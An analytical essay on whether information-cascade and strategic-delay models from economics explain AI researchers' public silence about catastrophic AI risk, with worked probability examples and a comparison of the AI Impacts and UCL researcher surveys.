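# Limits of information cascade models as explanations of expert silence about AI risk

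## The cascade model and the silence it is meant to explain

In an information cascade, people who see earlier choices rationally make the same choice regardless of their own evidence. Economists developed the idea in the early 1990s to explain fads, fashions and other cases where many people suddenly behave alike. Some people now use it, or a similar idea, to explain why researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) said little in public about catastrophic risk. Here, "silence" means not saying in public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whatever one thinks privately.

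Whether the explanation is right affects how much evidence the silence provides about AI risk. If most researchers looked into the question and found little to fear, their silence is evidence that there is little to fear. But if most of them saw that others were quiet and assumed they had looked into it, the silence may reflect the judgement of two or three people.

Suppose a researcher, Carol, works on language models, and a result from her own laboratory gives her some reason to think that much more capable systems could escape their designers' control. Two respected colleagues, Ann and Bob, have been in the field as long as she has and have never publicly said anything like this. Carol reasons that they must have come across evidence of their own, and that they would have spoken if it had pointed to the same danger. She concludes that they probably know better, and she says nothing. She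 is silent because she has reasonably lowered her estimate of the danger, not because anyone has threatened her or because she wants to please anyone. When Dan later gets a troubling result of his own, he sees three silent colleagues, including Carol.

### Who has applied the idea to AI

The applications are mostly informal. The closest is an essay by Grace (2021) for the research group AI Impacts, which answered Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that no "fire alarm" would ever make it socially safe to act on worries about AI. She described the mechanism she took him to have in mind. People dislike looking frightened, so they react less to ambiguous signs of danger when others are watching. They also look to one another for evidence of how much danger there is. Each person therefore takes the others' calm as a sign of safety, and then underreacts on top of that.

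A cascade can start when people take others' calm as evidence that there is no danger. Fear of looking frightened is different, because the cascade model assumes that people don't care how they look. Grace tentatively accepted the mechanism but doubted that it paralyses a group permanently. She expected concern to rise slowly as evidence accumulated and a few people risked embarrassment by raising the problem early.

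The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raised a related concern, that people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive may treat one another's forecasts as independent impressions when all of them trace back to the same ten or so people. The post is about a community that talks about AI constantly, so it doesn't explain silence, but the mistake it describes will matter below. The magazine Fortune (2026) has applied Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, to the spread of alarm about AI. This kind of cascade is meant to explain why people start talking.

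*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), which set out the original model, applied it to science. It pointed out that even among physicists, few can examine the evidence for every major theory. Most must accept the decisions of others, so a theory's success should depend on the reputation of its early exponents. The paper offered this as an illustration, without data. Nobody seems to have fitted the model to the record of which AI researchers spoke about AI risk and when.

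### The model step by step

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) describes a hundred people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private signal, which is evidence, unseen by the others, about which restaurant is better. All the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to go first.

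The first person picks A. The second infers that the first person's signal favored A. Her own signal favors B and cancels it, so she falls back on the slight initial lean toward A and picks A too. She would have picked A whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All hundred eat at A. If choosing A stands for staying silent, one reassured researcher who chooses first is enough to silence ninety-nine worried ones.

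Banerjee's formal model is more complicated than his story, with a continuous range of options of which only one has a payoff. Most people learn the two-option example of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch instead. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) retold that example nearly thirty years later with characters named Ann, Bob and Carol. Applied to AI researchers, it runs as follows.

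- The world is in one of two equally likely states. Either the risk is serious and speaking is the right choice, or it is not and silence is.
- Each researcher receives a private signal, worrying or reassuring, which is correct with probability p, where p is more than one half. Given the true state, the signals are independent of one another.
- The researchers choose one at a time, in an order that nobody controls and everybody knows. Each either speaks (the economists' "adopt") or stays silent ("reject"), having seen every earlier choice but none of the signals behind them.
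- Each gains 1 if the choice matches the true state and 0 if it does not. So each picks whichever choice is more likely to be right, and tosses a fair coin when the two are equally likely.

Ann goes first, so she has only her own signal to go on. She speaks if it is worrying and stays silent if it is reassuring, so anyone who sees her choice knows her signal.

Suppose Ann stays silent. If Bob's signal is also reassuring, he stays silent too. If his is worrying, it exactly offsets Ann's and he tosses a coin to decide. Bob's silence is therefore slightly ambiguous, since it could come from a reassuring signal or from a worrying one followed by a coin toss.

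If Ann and Bob chose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol follows her own signal, as Ann did. If both stayed silent, Carol stays silent whatever her signal. Suppose p = 0.7 and her signal is worrying. Ann and Bob both stay silent with probability 0.595 if the risk is not serious and 0.195 if it is, so the odds from their silence are about 3 to 1 that the risk is not serious. Carol's signal favors a serious risk by 7 to 3. The combined odds are about 1.3 to 1 that the risk is not serious, so Carol says nothing even though she puts the chance that it is serious at 43 percent.

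Everyone after Carol is in her position. More generally, the only part of the history that matters to a researcher is the lead that one choice has over the other. At a lead of zero, researchers follow their own signals. At a lead of one, a researcher whose signal agrees with the majority joins it, and one whose signal disagrees flips a coin. At a lead of two, the cascade begins, and in this model it never ends.

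A cascade also begins quickly. It is delayed only if Ann and Bob choose differently, then Carol and Dan do, and so on in pairs. When p = 0.7, the two members of a pair choose differently with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The chance that no cascade has started after ten researchers is about 1 in 2,500, and on average fewer than three people choose before one starts.

How often is it the wrong cascade? Suppose that the risk is in fact serious. Ann and Bob both speak if both have correct signals (probability p²), or if Ann's is correct, Bob's is wrong and the coin lands on speaking (half of p(1 − p)). Together that makes p(p + 1)/2. If the pair splits, the next two start afresh, so the eventual chance of the correct cascade is this figure divided by the chance that a pair does not split:

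p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

With p = 0.7, the probability of a correct cascade is (0.7 × 1.7) / (2 × 0.79) = 1.19 / 1.58, or 75.3 percent. This leaves a 24.7 percent chance that a field facing a serious risk settles into silence.

These figures depend on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. In a later version of their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that undecided people follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin. Bob's choice then always reveals his signal, and the formula becomes p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

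| Accuracy of each signal (p) | Right cascade, ties broken by coin | Wrong cascade, ties broken by coin | Right cascade, ties broken by own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% | 37% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 25% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 14% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 6% | 99% |

People who bring up cascades in arguments about AI usually want to show that the silence was a mistake, but the model shows only that the silence is weak evidence of safety. With equal starting odds and p = 0.7, an outsider who sees a field in a cascade of silence should put the chance of serious risk at about 25 percent, compared with 30 percent after a single reassuring signal. The silence of a thousand researchers in a cascade is therefore only slightly stronger evidence of safety than one researcher's reassuring result.

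### Why the evidence stays private, and why the silence should be easy to break

The loss is large compared with what the researchers collectively know. If they could read one another's signals, the majority of 25 signals at p = 0.7 would be right about 98 percent of the time, and accuracy would approach certainty as signals were added. In the cascade, the later signals never affect what anyone does. Dan stays silent whether or not his laboratory result was troubling, so nobody can learn from his silence. His choice is rational for him, because his payoff doesn't include the benefit that honestly revealing his evidence would have for Eve, who comes after him.

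The order of the signals therefore matters a great deal. If the first two researchers have worrying signals and the next two have reassuring ones, everybody speaks, but if the same four signals come in the opposite order, nobody speaks.

Reputation makes matters worse, even when it tracks real expertise. Suppose everybody knows that Ann's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time. Bob now defers to her even when his signal disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The whole field's behaviour then reflects only Ann's evidence, and the field's accuracy falls from 75 percent to 71. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy in their 2021 survey: according to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. In the original story, Carol looked at *respected* colleagues, and that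 is the case in which a cascade starts soonest and carries the least information.

The same thinness makes cascades fragile, meaning that a small amount of new public information can overturn them. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in their 1992 paper that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can be enough, however long the cascade has lasted. Suppose that a thousand researchers have stayed silent and then somebody publishes a worrying result, as reliable as any one private signal. The odds in favour of silence were about 3 to 1 after Bob, and they are still 3 to 1, because the later silences added no information. The published result cuts them to 1.3 to 1. The next researcher with a worrying signal of her own now puts the chance of serious risk at 64 percent and speaks, while one with a reassuring signal still says nothing. People's choices depend on their own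 evidence again, so the field can settle either way.

A wrong cascade becomes unlikely if public evidence keeps arriving, even in small amounts. For p = 0.75, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that the chance of being in the right cascade by the thousandth person rises from 81 percent with no public signals to 86 percent with an average of one, and to 98 percent with an average of ten. The mere possibility that the true state has changed can also end a cascade. In their example, after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 10 percent chance that the state is drawn afresh, and so a 5 percent chance that it really changes. If signals are 90 percent accurate, behaviour reverses more than 9 percent of the time, because people who reconsider sometimes change course even though the state has not changed.

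The cascade explanation can be tested, because it predicts that silence should be most stable when a field gets little public news about the risk, and fragile when news is frequent or people suspect that the technology has changed in kind. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasted cascades with conformity enforced by sanctions, which tends to withstand small shocks and grow sturdier the longer it lasts.

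A popular version of the argument lacks this feature. People often put it as "thousands of experts can't all be missing something", which counts every silent colleague as a separate piece of evidence. This is the error criticised in the forum post on AI timelines, and a rational person in the 1992 model does not make it. With p = 0.7, someone who made it would see ten silent colleagues and conclude that the odds were about 4,800 to 1 in favour of silence, when the true figure is about 3 to 1. One worrying publication would do little to change their mind. Crowds that double-count in this way can stay wrong for a long time, so anyone who uses the cascade model to explain a long and stubborn silence has probably slipped from the rational version into this one.

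### What the model takes for granted

For their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for examples that fit their model, in which people act in sequence, combine private signals with what they see others do, learn from others' actions rather than their words, and face no sanctions or other outside pressures towards uniformity. They relaxed some of these conditions, so the order need not be strictly linear and people need only see a running tally of earlier choices instead of the full history. Four assumptions still matter most when one applies the model to AI researchers.

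In the cascade model, people act in a fixed order, and each person gets one turn and has to take it. Banerjee says that his first decision maker cannot put off her choice. A researcher who stays silent this year, by contrast, can speak next year or in ten years. A setting like this, where people choose when to act, has free timing, which economists call "endogenous timing". Bikhchandani and colleagues noticed that once people can delay at some loss to themselves, everyone has a reason to let somebody else go first and learn from that person's choice. They suggested that the best-informed would tend to move first, since they gain least from waiting, but they did not build this into the model.

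The model also requires that Dan can see that Carol made a choice. Anyone can see that a diner in restaurant A did not choose restaurant B, but a researcher who weighed the evidence and decided to keep quiet looks the same as one who has never thought about the matter. Bikhchandani and colleagues accept a running tally of people's decisions as a substitute for the full history, but nobody keeps a tally of decisions to stay silent.

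The model also assumes that private signals come in two kinds, are equally strong and independent of one another, and take no effort to obtain. Two researchers who have read the same ten papers do not have independent signals, and a researcher who has never looked into AI risk has no signal. If signals vary in strength, a strong enough one can outweigh what a researcher's colleagues appear to think.

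The last assumption is that researchers care only about being right. In the model, nobody loses a grant, a friend or a reputation by speaking, and nobody gains by being original. Both omissions matter, and they bias the model in opposite directions. Banerjee considered rewards for originality himself, using academia as his example because it emphasizes being first. If the first person to pick the correct option gets a sufficiently larger prize, people follow their own signals for longer, but they still herd once enough others have chosen the same option. A modest extra prize doesn't delay herding.

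The payoffs also contain a less obvious assumption about how sure one has to be before speaking. The model sets both the starting probability of serious risk and the threshold for speaking at one half. If researchers instead start at 50 percent but think a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is reason enough to speak, Ann speaks even with a reassuring signal, which only lowers her estimate to 30 percent. Everyone after her speaks too, and the result is a cascade of speech. A cascade of silence like the one worked out above requires researchers to start close enough to their threshold that a single piece of evidence can tip them either way. Perhaps many did, though this would have to be argued for. If, for example, their starting belief and threshold were both 2 percent, the chances of a right or wrong cascade in each state would be the same as before.

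### The rival accounts

Other explanations of the silence change one or more of these assumptions, or do without the cascade altogether.

- Waiting: researchers who can choose when to speak hold back, because colleagues who go first may reveal something worth knowing.
- Pluralistic ignorance: many members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not.
- Norms and penalties: researchers stay silent because they expect their colleagues to do so and expect disapproval, or something worse, if they speak.
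- Reputational herding: researchers copy others to protect their standing as competent judges, not because the others' choices are informative.
- Sincere disbelief: the silent researchers did not think the risk was serious.

Reputational herding is the easiest of these to confuse with a cascade, because in both cases people follow those who moved before them. Banerjee distinguished the two by comparing his model with an earlier one by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which decision makers gain by convincing an employer or client that they are right. In Banerjee's model, people keep all the returns from their choices and have no employer or client to convince.

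One way to tell the accounts apart is to ask Carol in confidence how worried she is. In a cascade, she would say 43 percent, though her signal alone would have put her at 70, because she has taken her colleagues' silence as information. Under pluralistic ignorance, she would say 70 and guess that few of her colleagues felt the same. If penalties keep her quiet, she would also say 70, but she might know that half the department agrees with her. If she is waiting for someone else to go first, she may still be just as worried, and her silence may be temporary. If sincere disbelief explains her silence, she never had a worrying signal to set aside.

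Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and concluded, "our survey suggests not". Sincere disbelief could explain this result, but so could a cascade of silence, because people in such a cascade also come to think the danger less likely than not. Low reported worry therefore cannot by itself show whether researchers examined the risk and dismissed it or nearly all assumed that somebody else had.

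## What researchers said in surveys and what they said in public

A researcher who has never said in public that AI could cause a catastrophe is in one of four positions:

- She has never considered the question.
- She has considered it and dismissed the risk.
- She is worried and keeps it to herself.
- She is worried but says so only in private.

Some researchers say nothing publicly about AI risk because they have dismissed it, some because they have never considered it, and some despite being worried. Only the worried researchers' silence conflicts with their own view. The others' silence needs no special explanation, because people don't usually warn about dangers they don't believe in or haven't thought about. The public hears just as little from researchers who never considered the risk as from those who dismissed it, but silence from never having considered it is much weaker evidence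 of safety.

In the cascade example, Carol's silence matches her own view, because her colleagues' silence has changed that view. A cascade therefore does not produce a gap between what researchers say in confidence and what they say in public. Pluralistic ignorance and fear of penalties do, so the size of the gap helps distinguish them from a cascade.

There is some testimony of a gap between what people say privately and publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press. "I hear the same people express fear privately," he wrote in a post quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, which sounds more like inattention than concealment.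 One departing employee's account can show that both kinds of silence exist, but surveys are needed to show how common they are.

### Four waves of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish machine learning papers four times. Katja Grace, who wrote the essay on fire alarms, led all four surveys and defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The questions have stayed almost the same, so the answers are comparable over time.

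| Wave | Authors invited | Response rate | Median probability of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | Somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | Two conferences | About 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2023 | Six publication venues | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| December 2024 | Six publication venues | 10% | 10% on the general wording |

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the 2016 wave went to researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents estimated how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would be for humans. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the median probabilities: 20 percent for an extremely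 good outcome, 25 percent for a good one, 10 percent for a bad one and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on minimizing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 percent wanted a lower one. The typical respondent thus thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one but already saw a real chance of disaster, years before the recent wave of warnings.

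AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the survey with recent authors from the same two conferences, and 738 people answered. It also asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and their median was 10 percent.

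AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a much larger wave, in which 2,778 of about 20,000 people contacted responded. This wave added a version of the extinction question limited to the next hundred years. The median answer was again 5 percent for every wording except the one about loss of control, where it was 10 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on this wave, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

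The median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median given for extinction from AI by any route. The two medians are inconsistent, since loss of control is only one of those routes and can't be more probable than all of them together. No individual respondent gave inconsistent answers, because the survey gave each wording to a different random group. But an estimate that doubles when the question becomes narrower is a rough impression at best.

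The newest wave gives the best current picture, though its answers were more than 18 months old when published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general wording, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

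Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the median answer in December 2024 was 10 percent, with a quarter of the researchers putting the risk at 1 percent or lower and another quarter at 25 percent or higher. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. With views this far apart, no single explanation of silence is likely to cover everyone.

The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Coxon's account suggests that people inside those companies are more frightened than the average author. But a University College London survey found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, although most firms are not frontier laboratories.

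### What researchers name when nobody mentions extinction

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods and results of the UCL survey behind the Responsible AI UK article. In June and July 2024, about five months before the latest AI Impacts wave, the team emailed 99,516 people with papers in four AI-related categories of a preprint repository, and analysed 4,260 responses. The sample was broader than AI Impacts' conference authors because it included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it.

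The survey had one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 answers and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and the effect on jobs at 7.1. Existential risk was at 3.4 percent.

This seems to contradict the AI Impacts survey. If half the field sees at least a 10 percent chance of something like extinction, we would expect more researchers to name it.

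The two surveys' results differ mostly because the surveys measure different things. AI Impacts asks how likely an outcome is, while the UCL team asked which worry comes first. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe some decades away, and is certain that AI is already spreading false information, may well name misinformation as her greatest worry without changing her estimate of catastrophe.

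Even in AI Impacts' own survey, which critics accuse of inflating concern about extinction, researchers worried more about misinformation than about powerful AI with badly set goals. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts asked respondents in the December 2024 wave how concerning various developments over the next thirty years would be. Eighty-three percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77 percent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 percent about powerful AI with badly set goals.

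The 3.4 percent also depends on how the coders defined their categories. The UCL team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately, although AI Impacts' extinction question covers severe disempowerment and one of its versions is about control. Combining all three still gives a small minority, at most 8.4 percent, since one answer could fall into more than one category.

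Another UCL result is harder to reconcile with the AI Impacts numbers. Eighty-seven percent of UCL respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In the AI Impacts sample, 26 percent gave at least a one in four chance of extinction or something similar. Someone could believe in a risk that large and still think AI worthwhile on balance, but only if they expected enormous benefits. Differences between the samples may explain part of the mismatch. Another part is probably that some people who write "25 percent" in a survey don't believe it in the way they believe things they act on.

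The UCL answers also contain direct evidence of sincere disbelief. One respondent, who worried about how people would use AI, had considered the danger from AI itself and dismissed it, writing that "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5 percent, against 1 percent of those who did not). People who do not expect such a system have little reason to fear it, so their silence reflects what they believe.

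### Does the question create the worry?

O'Donovan and colleagues say that the framing of the AI Impacts surveys undermines their value. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters with special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They add that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the framing and the organisation's funding links.

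Critics complain that the surveys draw the wrong respondents, because people who already fear AI are keener to take part, and that the question itself gives people a number they didn't already have in mind.

Grace has a strong reply to the complaint that the people who answer are unrepresentative. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 so that people without a special interest would also take part. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that people who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 percent.

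*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a nearly identical question from people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the 2023 AI Impacts median of 5 percent. These people had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the AI Impacts respondents. If AI Impacts had mostly reached people like them, its median would probably have been well above 5 percent.

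The UCL survey is at least as open to this complaint. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 percent, which counts only the 4,260 people included in the analysis. The UCL team also acknowledges that its respondents were probably self-selected to some extent.

Grace's answer to the complaint about wording is weaker. She points out that several versions of the question gave similar results, but every version mentions extinction and asks for a probability, so their agreement can't show how people would answer a question that did neither. She also discusses a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave odds in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction probabilities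 were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that she knows of only one study that found this, that someone who means a tiny number would type 0 or 1 rather than 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. These are reasonable points against the idea that 5 percent means one in a million, but they don't show that the true figure is 5 percent, and she herself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

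Her best argument about selection also implies that many respondents had no worry to hide before they took the survey. If people who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines give a median of 5 percent, then many respondents came up with that number only when asked. They should be counted as inattentive, even though their answers put them among those who see a risk of extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

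### How large the gap can be

The share of worried researchers who have spoken publicly depends heavily on what counts as worried. The table compares four possible definitions for a field of 20,000 researchers, roughly the number AI Impacts wrote to, using an illustrative figure of 500 worried researchers who have spoken publicly.

| Who counts as worried | Share | Worried researchers | Worried but publicly silent |
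|---|---|---|---|
| Names existential risk as greatest worry | 3.4% | 680 | 180 |
| Gives at least a 25% chance of extinction or similar | 26% | 5,200 | 4,700 |
| Has substantial or extreme concern about AI causing a catastrophe | 43% | 8,600 | 8,100 |
| Gives at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar | 51% | 10,200 | 9,700 |

The smallest figure comes from the UCL sample and the other three from AI Impacts' December 2024 wave. All four rest on the assumption that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. The smallest understates private worry because it leaves out everyone who is seriously concerned about extinction but more concerned about something else. The largest overstates it because it includes people who had barely thought about the subject before the survey.

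On these numbers, sincere disbelief and inattention explain about half of the silence under the broadest definition of worry, and about three quarters if worry means a one in four chance. The rest could still be several thousand people, and the surveys can't show how many of them have told colleagues what they think. The extinction questions also don't measure what respondents believe their colleagues think, which the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 asked language researchers on other contested questions.

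Some of the disbelief may also be second-hand, since researchers in a cascade of silence would report low estimates too.

Public statements about AI risk also changed without a matching change in survey answers. The median probability that surveyed researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in 2016 and still 5 percent in October 2023, five months after many of the field's best-known scientists had signed a public statement about extinction from AI. The signatories may have changed their minds while the typical respondent did not, but a rise in the typical respondent's estimate cannot explain why scientists spoke out in 2023.

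## When nobody chooses in a fixed order

Thousands of AI researchers face the question of AI risk at the same time, and any of them can speak about it on any day. Silence is easier to reverse than a warning, because a researcher who has publicly warned of a catastrophe can announce that she has changed her mind but can't make people forget the warning.

That difference makes it more tempting to let colleagues go first. Economists who study free timing mostly write about firms deciding whether to invest in a project that might fail. Investing is a reasonable stand-in for speaking because both are visible to others, hard to undo, and worthwhile only if the facts turn out a certain way.

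In *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, Çelen and Hyndman (2012) built this asymmetry into a laboratory game. Over three stages, two subjects each chose between a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky one. They could switch from the safe option to the risky one later, but not back, and a subject who waited could see what the other had done. Subjects did delay, which is some evidence that people understand the value of waiting, at least when there is only one other person to watch and the experimenter has explained the rules.

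### What waiting is worth

Suppose a researcher gains 1 by speaking if the risk is serious, loses 1 by speaking if it is not, and gets 0 by staying silent. As before, the two states are equally likely at the start and each private signal is 70 percent accurate. A researcher with a worrying signal puts the chance of serious risk at 70 percent, so her expected gain from speaking now is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

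Now suppose that she could learn the signals of two colleagues before deciding.

| Colleagues' signals | Chance, given her own worrying signal | Her new estimate of serious risk | What she does | Contribution to expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both worrying | 37% | 93% | Speaks | 0.316 |
| One of each | 42% | 70% | Speaks | 0.168 |
| Both reassuring | 21% | 30% | Stays silent | 0 |

Learning first is worth 0.484 in total. The whole gain comes from the bottom row, where she avoids a warning that would probably have been wrong.

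She has to weigh this against what she loses by delaying, which economists express as a discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives one round later. Waiting is better if the factor exceeds 0.40/0.484, or about 0.83. A researcher who thinks that a warning loses a tenth of its value each year has a factor of 0.9 and would wait a year to hear from two colleagues, while one who thinks it loses a quarter would speak now.

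A single colleague's signal would not be worth any delay, because a reassuring one would only bring her back to even odds, where she is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. Four colleagues' signals raise the value of waiting to 0.537. Learning the truth for certain would raise it to 0.70, because she would speak only in the 70 percent of cases where she is right. So nobody with a discount factor below 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, would wait for any amount of information. Strategic waiting should therefore be most common among researchers who think the danger is far off, since someone who expects it within a few years loses more by delaying.

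But she sees her colleagues' signals only if they act on them. If every worried researcher waits, nobody speaks, and after a year she has learned nothing and her warning is worth less. A researcher who expects all the others to wait would do better to speak immediately, for 0.40 instead of 0.36. If she expects all the others to speak immediately, she would do better to wait, so neither "everyone speaks" nor "everyone waits" is stable.

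She could also ask two colleagues over lunch and learn their signals without delay. This is a weakness in the waiting story, but conversation doesn't prevent wrong cascades. In the 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a version of the fixed-order model in which each person sees the previous person's private signal as well as all earlier choices. Wrong cascades still form and can last forever. A few conversations give a researcher a few more signals, but the rest of the field's evidence stays private.

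### Reading other people's delay

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, worked out what happens in between. In their model, an unknown number of people get an opportunity to invest, and more people get one when returns will be high. Having an opportunity is therefore evidence that returns will be high, and seeing others invest is further evidence. Applied to AI, an opportunity corresponds to a worrying signal. People who receive one can speak or wait, and everyone else does nothing. A set of Ohio State lecture notes on the paper, with the same title, includes an example with two equally likely states that matches the one above except for the scale of the payoffs.

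What people do in each round depends on how optimistic they are about investing, given everything that has happened so far.

- If investing now has no positive expected value, nobody invests, and nobody ever will.
- If it is worth at least as much as waiting one round and then learning everything, everyone with an opportunity invests.
- Otherwise each person invests with a probability that makes investing now and waiting exactly equally attractive.

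The example starts in the last of these cases. It has a field of 20,000 researchers and a discount factor of 0.9 per year. The balancing probability, the chance that a given worried researcher speaks in the first year, is about 1 in 5,700. If the risk is serious, about 14,000 researchers are worried, and on average between two and three of them speak that year. If it is not serious, 6,000 are worried and about one speaks.

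Sometimes nobody speaks in the first year. The chance of this is about 9 percent if the risk is serious and 35 percent if it is not, so a silent year is evidence against serious risk. Each worried researcher lowers her estimate of the chance that the risk is serious from 70 percent to 37 percent. Speaking is then no longer worth it for anybody, and the field stays silent from that point on, even though 14,000 of its members may have evidence of danger.

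The expected number of speakers hardly depends on the size of the field, because each worried researcher is about twenty times as likely to speak in a field of 1,000 as in one of 20,000. Chamley and Gale proved the general result that, beyond a certain point, adding players only adds to the number who delay. Because each member of a larger field has more colleagues to wait for, the field's size gives no assurance in this model that somebody would have spoken up if there were anything to say, though people sometimes argue that it does.

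Herding depends on how quickly people can respond to one another. Chamley and Gale found that when rounds are very short, the game ends quickly in something like an information cascade, and investment collapses. When rounds are long enough, the herding disappears. Nica (2011), in *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision*, explains the collapse by noting that at least one person has to invest in every round to keep the process going. The process can therefore last only as many rounds as there are people, and if rounds are very short, it ends almost immediately. In the example, researchers who lose 10 percent of a warning's value each year would all speak at the first opportunity if they could hear from one another only once every six years, because they would lose more by missing a round than they could gain by learning from others. They would have much more reason to hold back if they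 talked constantly.

The mistakes are also nearly all failures to act. According to Ohio State's notes, when there are many patient people, investment surges only when they are almost sure that returns are high, so they almost never invest wrongly but can fail to invest when they should. In the example, when delay barely reduces payoffs, a worried researcher who waits ends up with 1 if the field speaks and 0 if it never does. Waiting must be worth the same 0.40 that she could get by speaking immediately. Since she puts the chance of serious risk at 70 percent, the field must speak in 0.40/0.70, or 57 percent, of the cases in which the risk is serious, and stay silent for good in the other 43 percent. The fixed-order model with the same signals gave a 25 percent chance of wrong silence and an equal chance of wrong alarm.

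The 43 percent figure depends on a set-up in which only worried people can act and everyone knows roughly how many people might have spoken. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that Christophe Chamley later studied a case in which everybody can invest and receives a direct signal, and found no such bias towards too little investment.

### The best-informed person goes first

Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, turned the 1992 suggestion that the best-informed tend to move first into a full model. Each person knows how reliable their own signal is, but not how reliable anyone else's is. Everyone waits, but the better a person's information, the less time they are willing to wait. The best-informed person therefore acts first, and everyone else, realising that the first to act must be the best informed, copies the choice at once.

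The result is a long silence followed by unanimity based on one signal, as it was when everyone deferred to a slightly better-informed Ann. The Sanhedrin's remedy of hearing the most senior judges last does not help here, because the best-informed person chooses to go first.

Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, corrected part of this by showing that Zhang's cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme, either high or low. Zhang's finding of delay still holds, so waiting for the best-informed person is a more robust prediction than copying that person.

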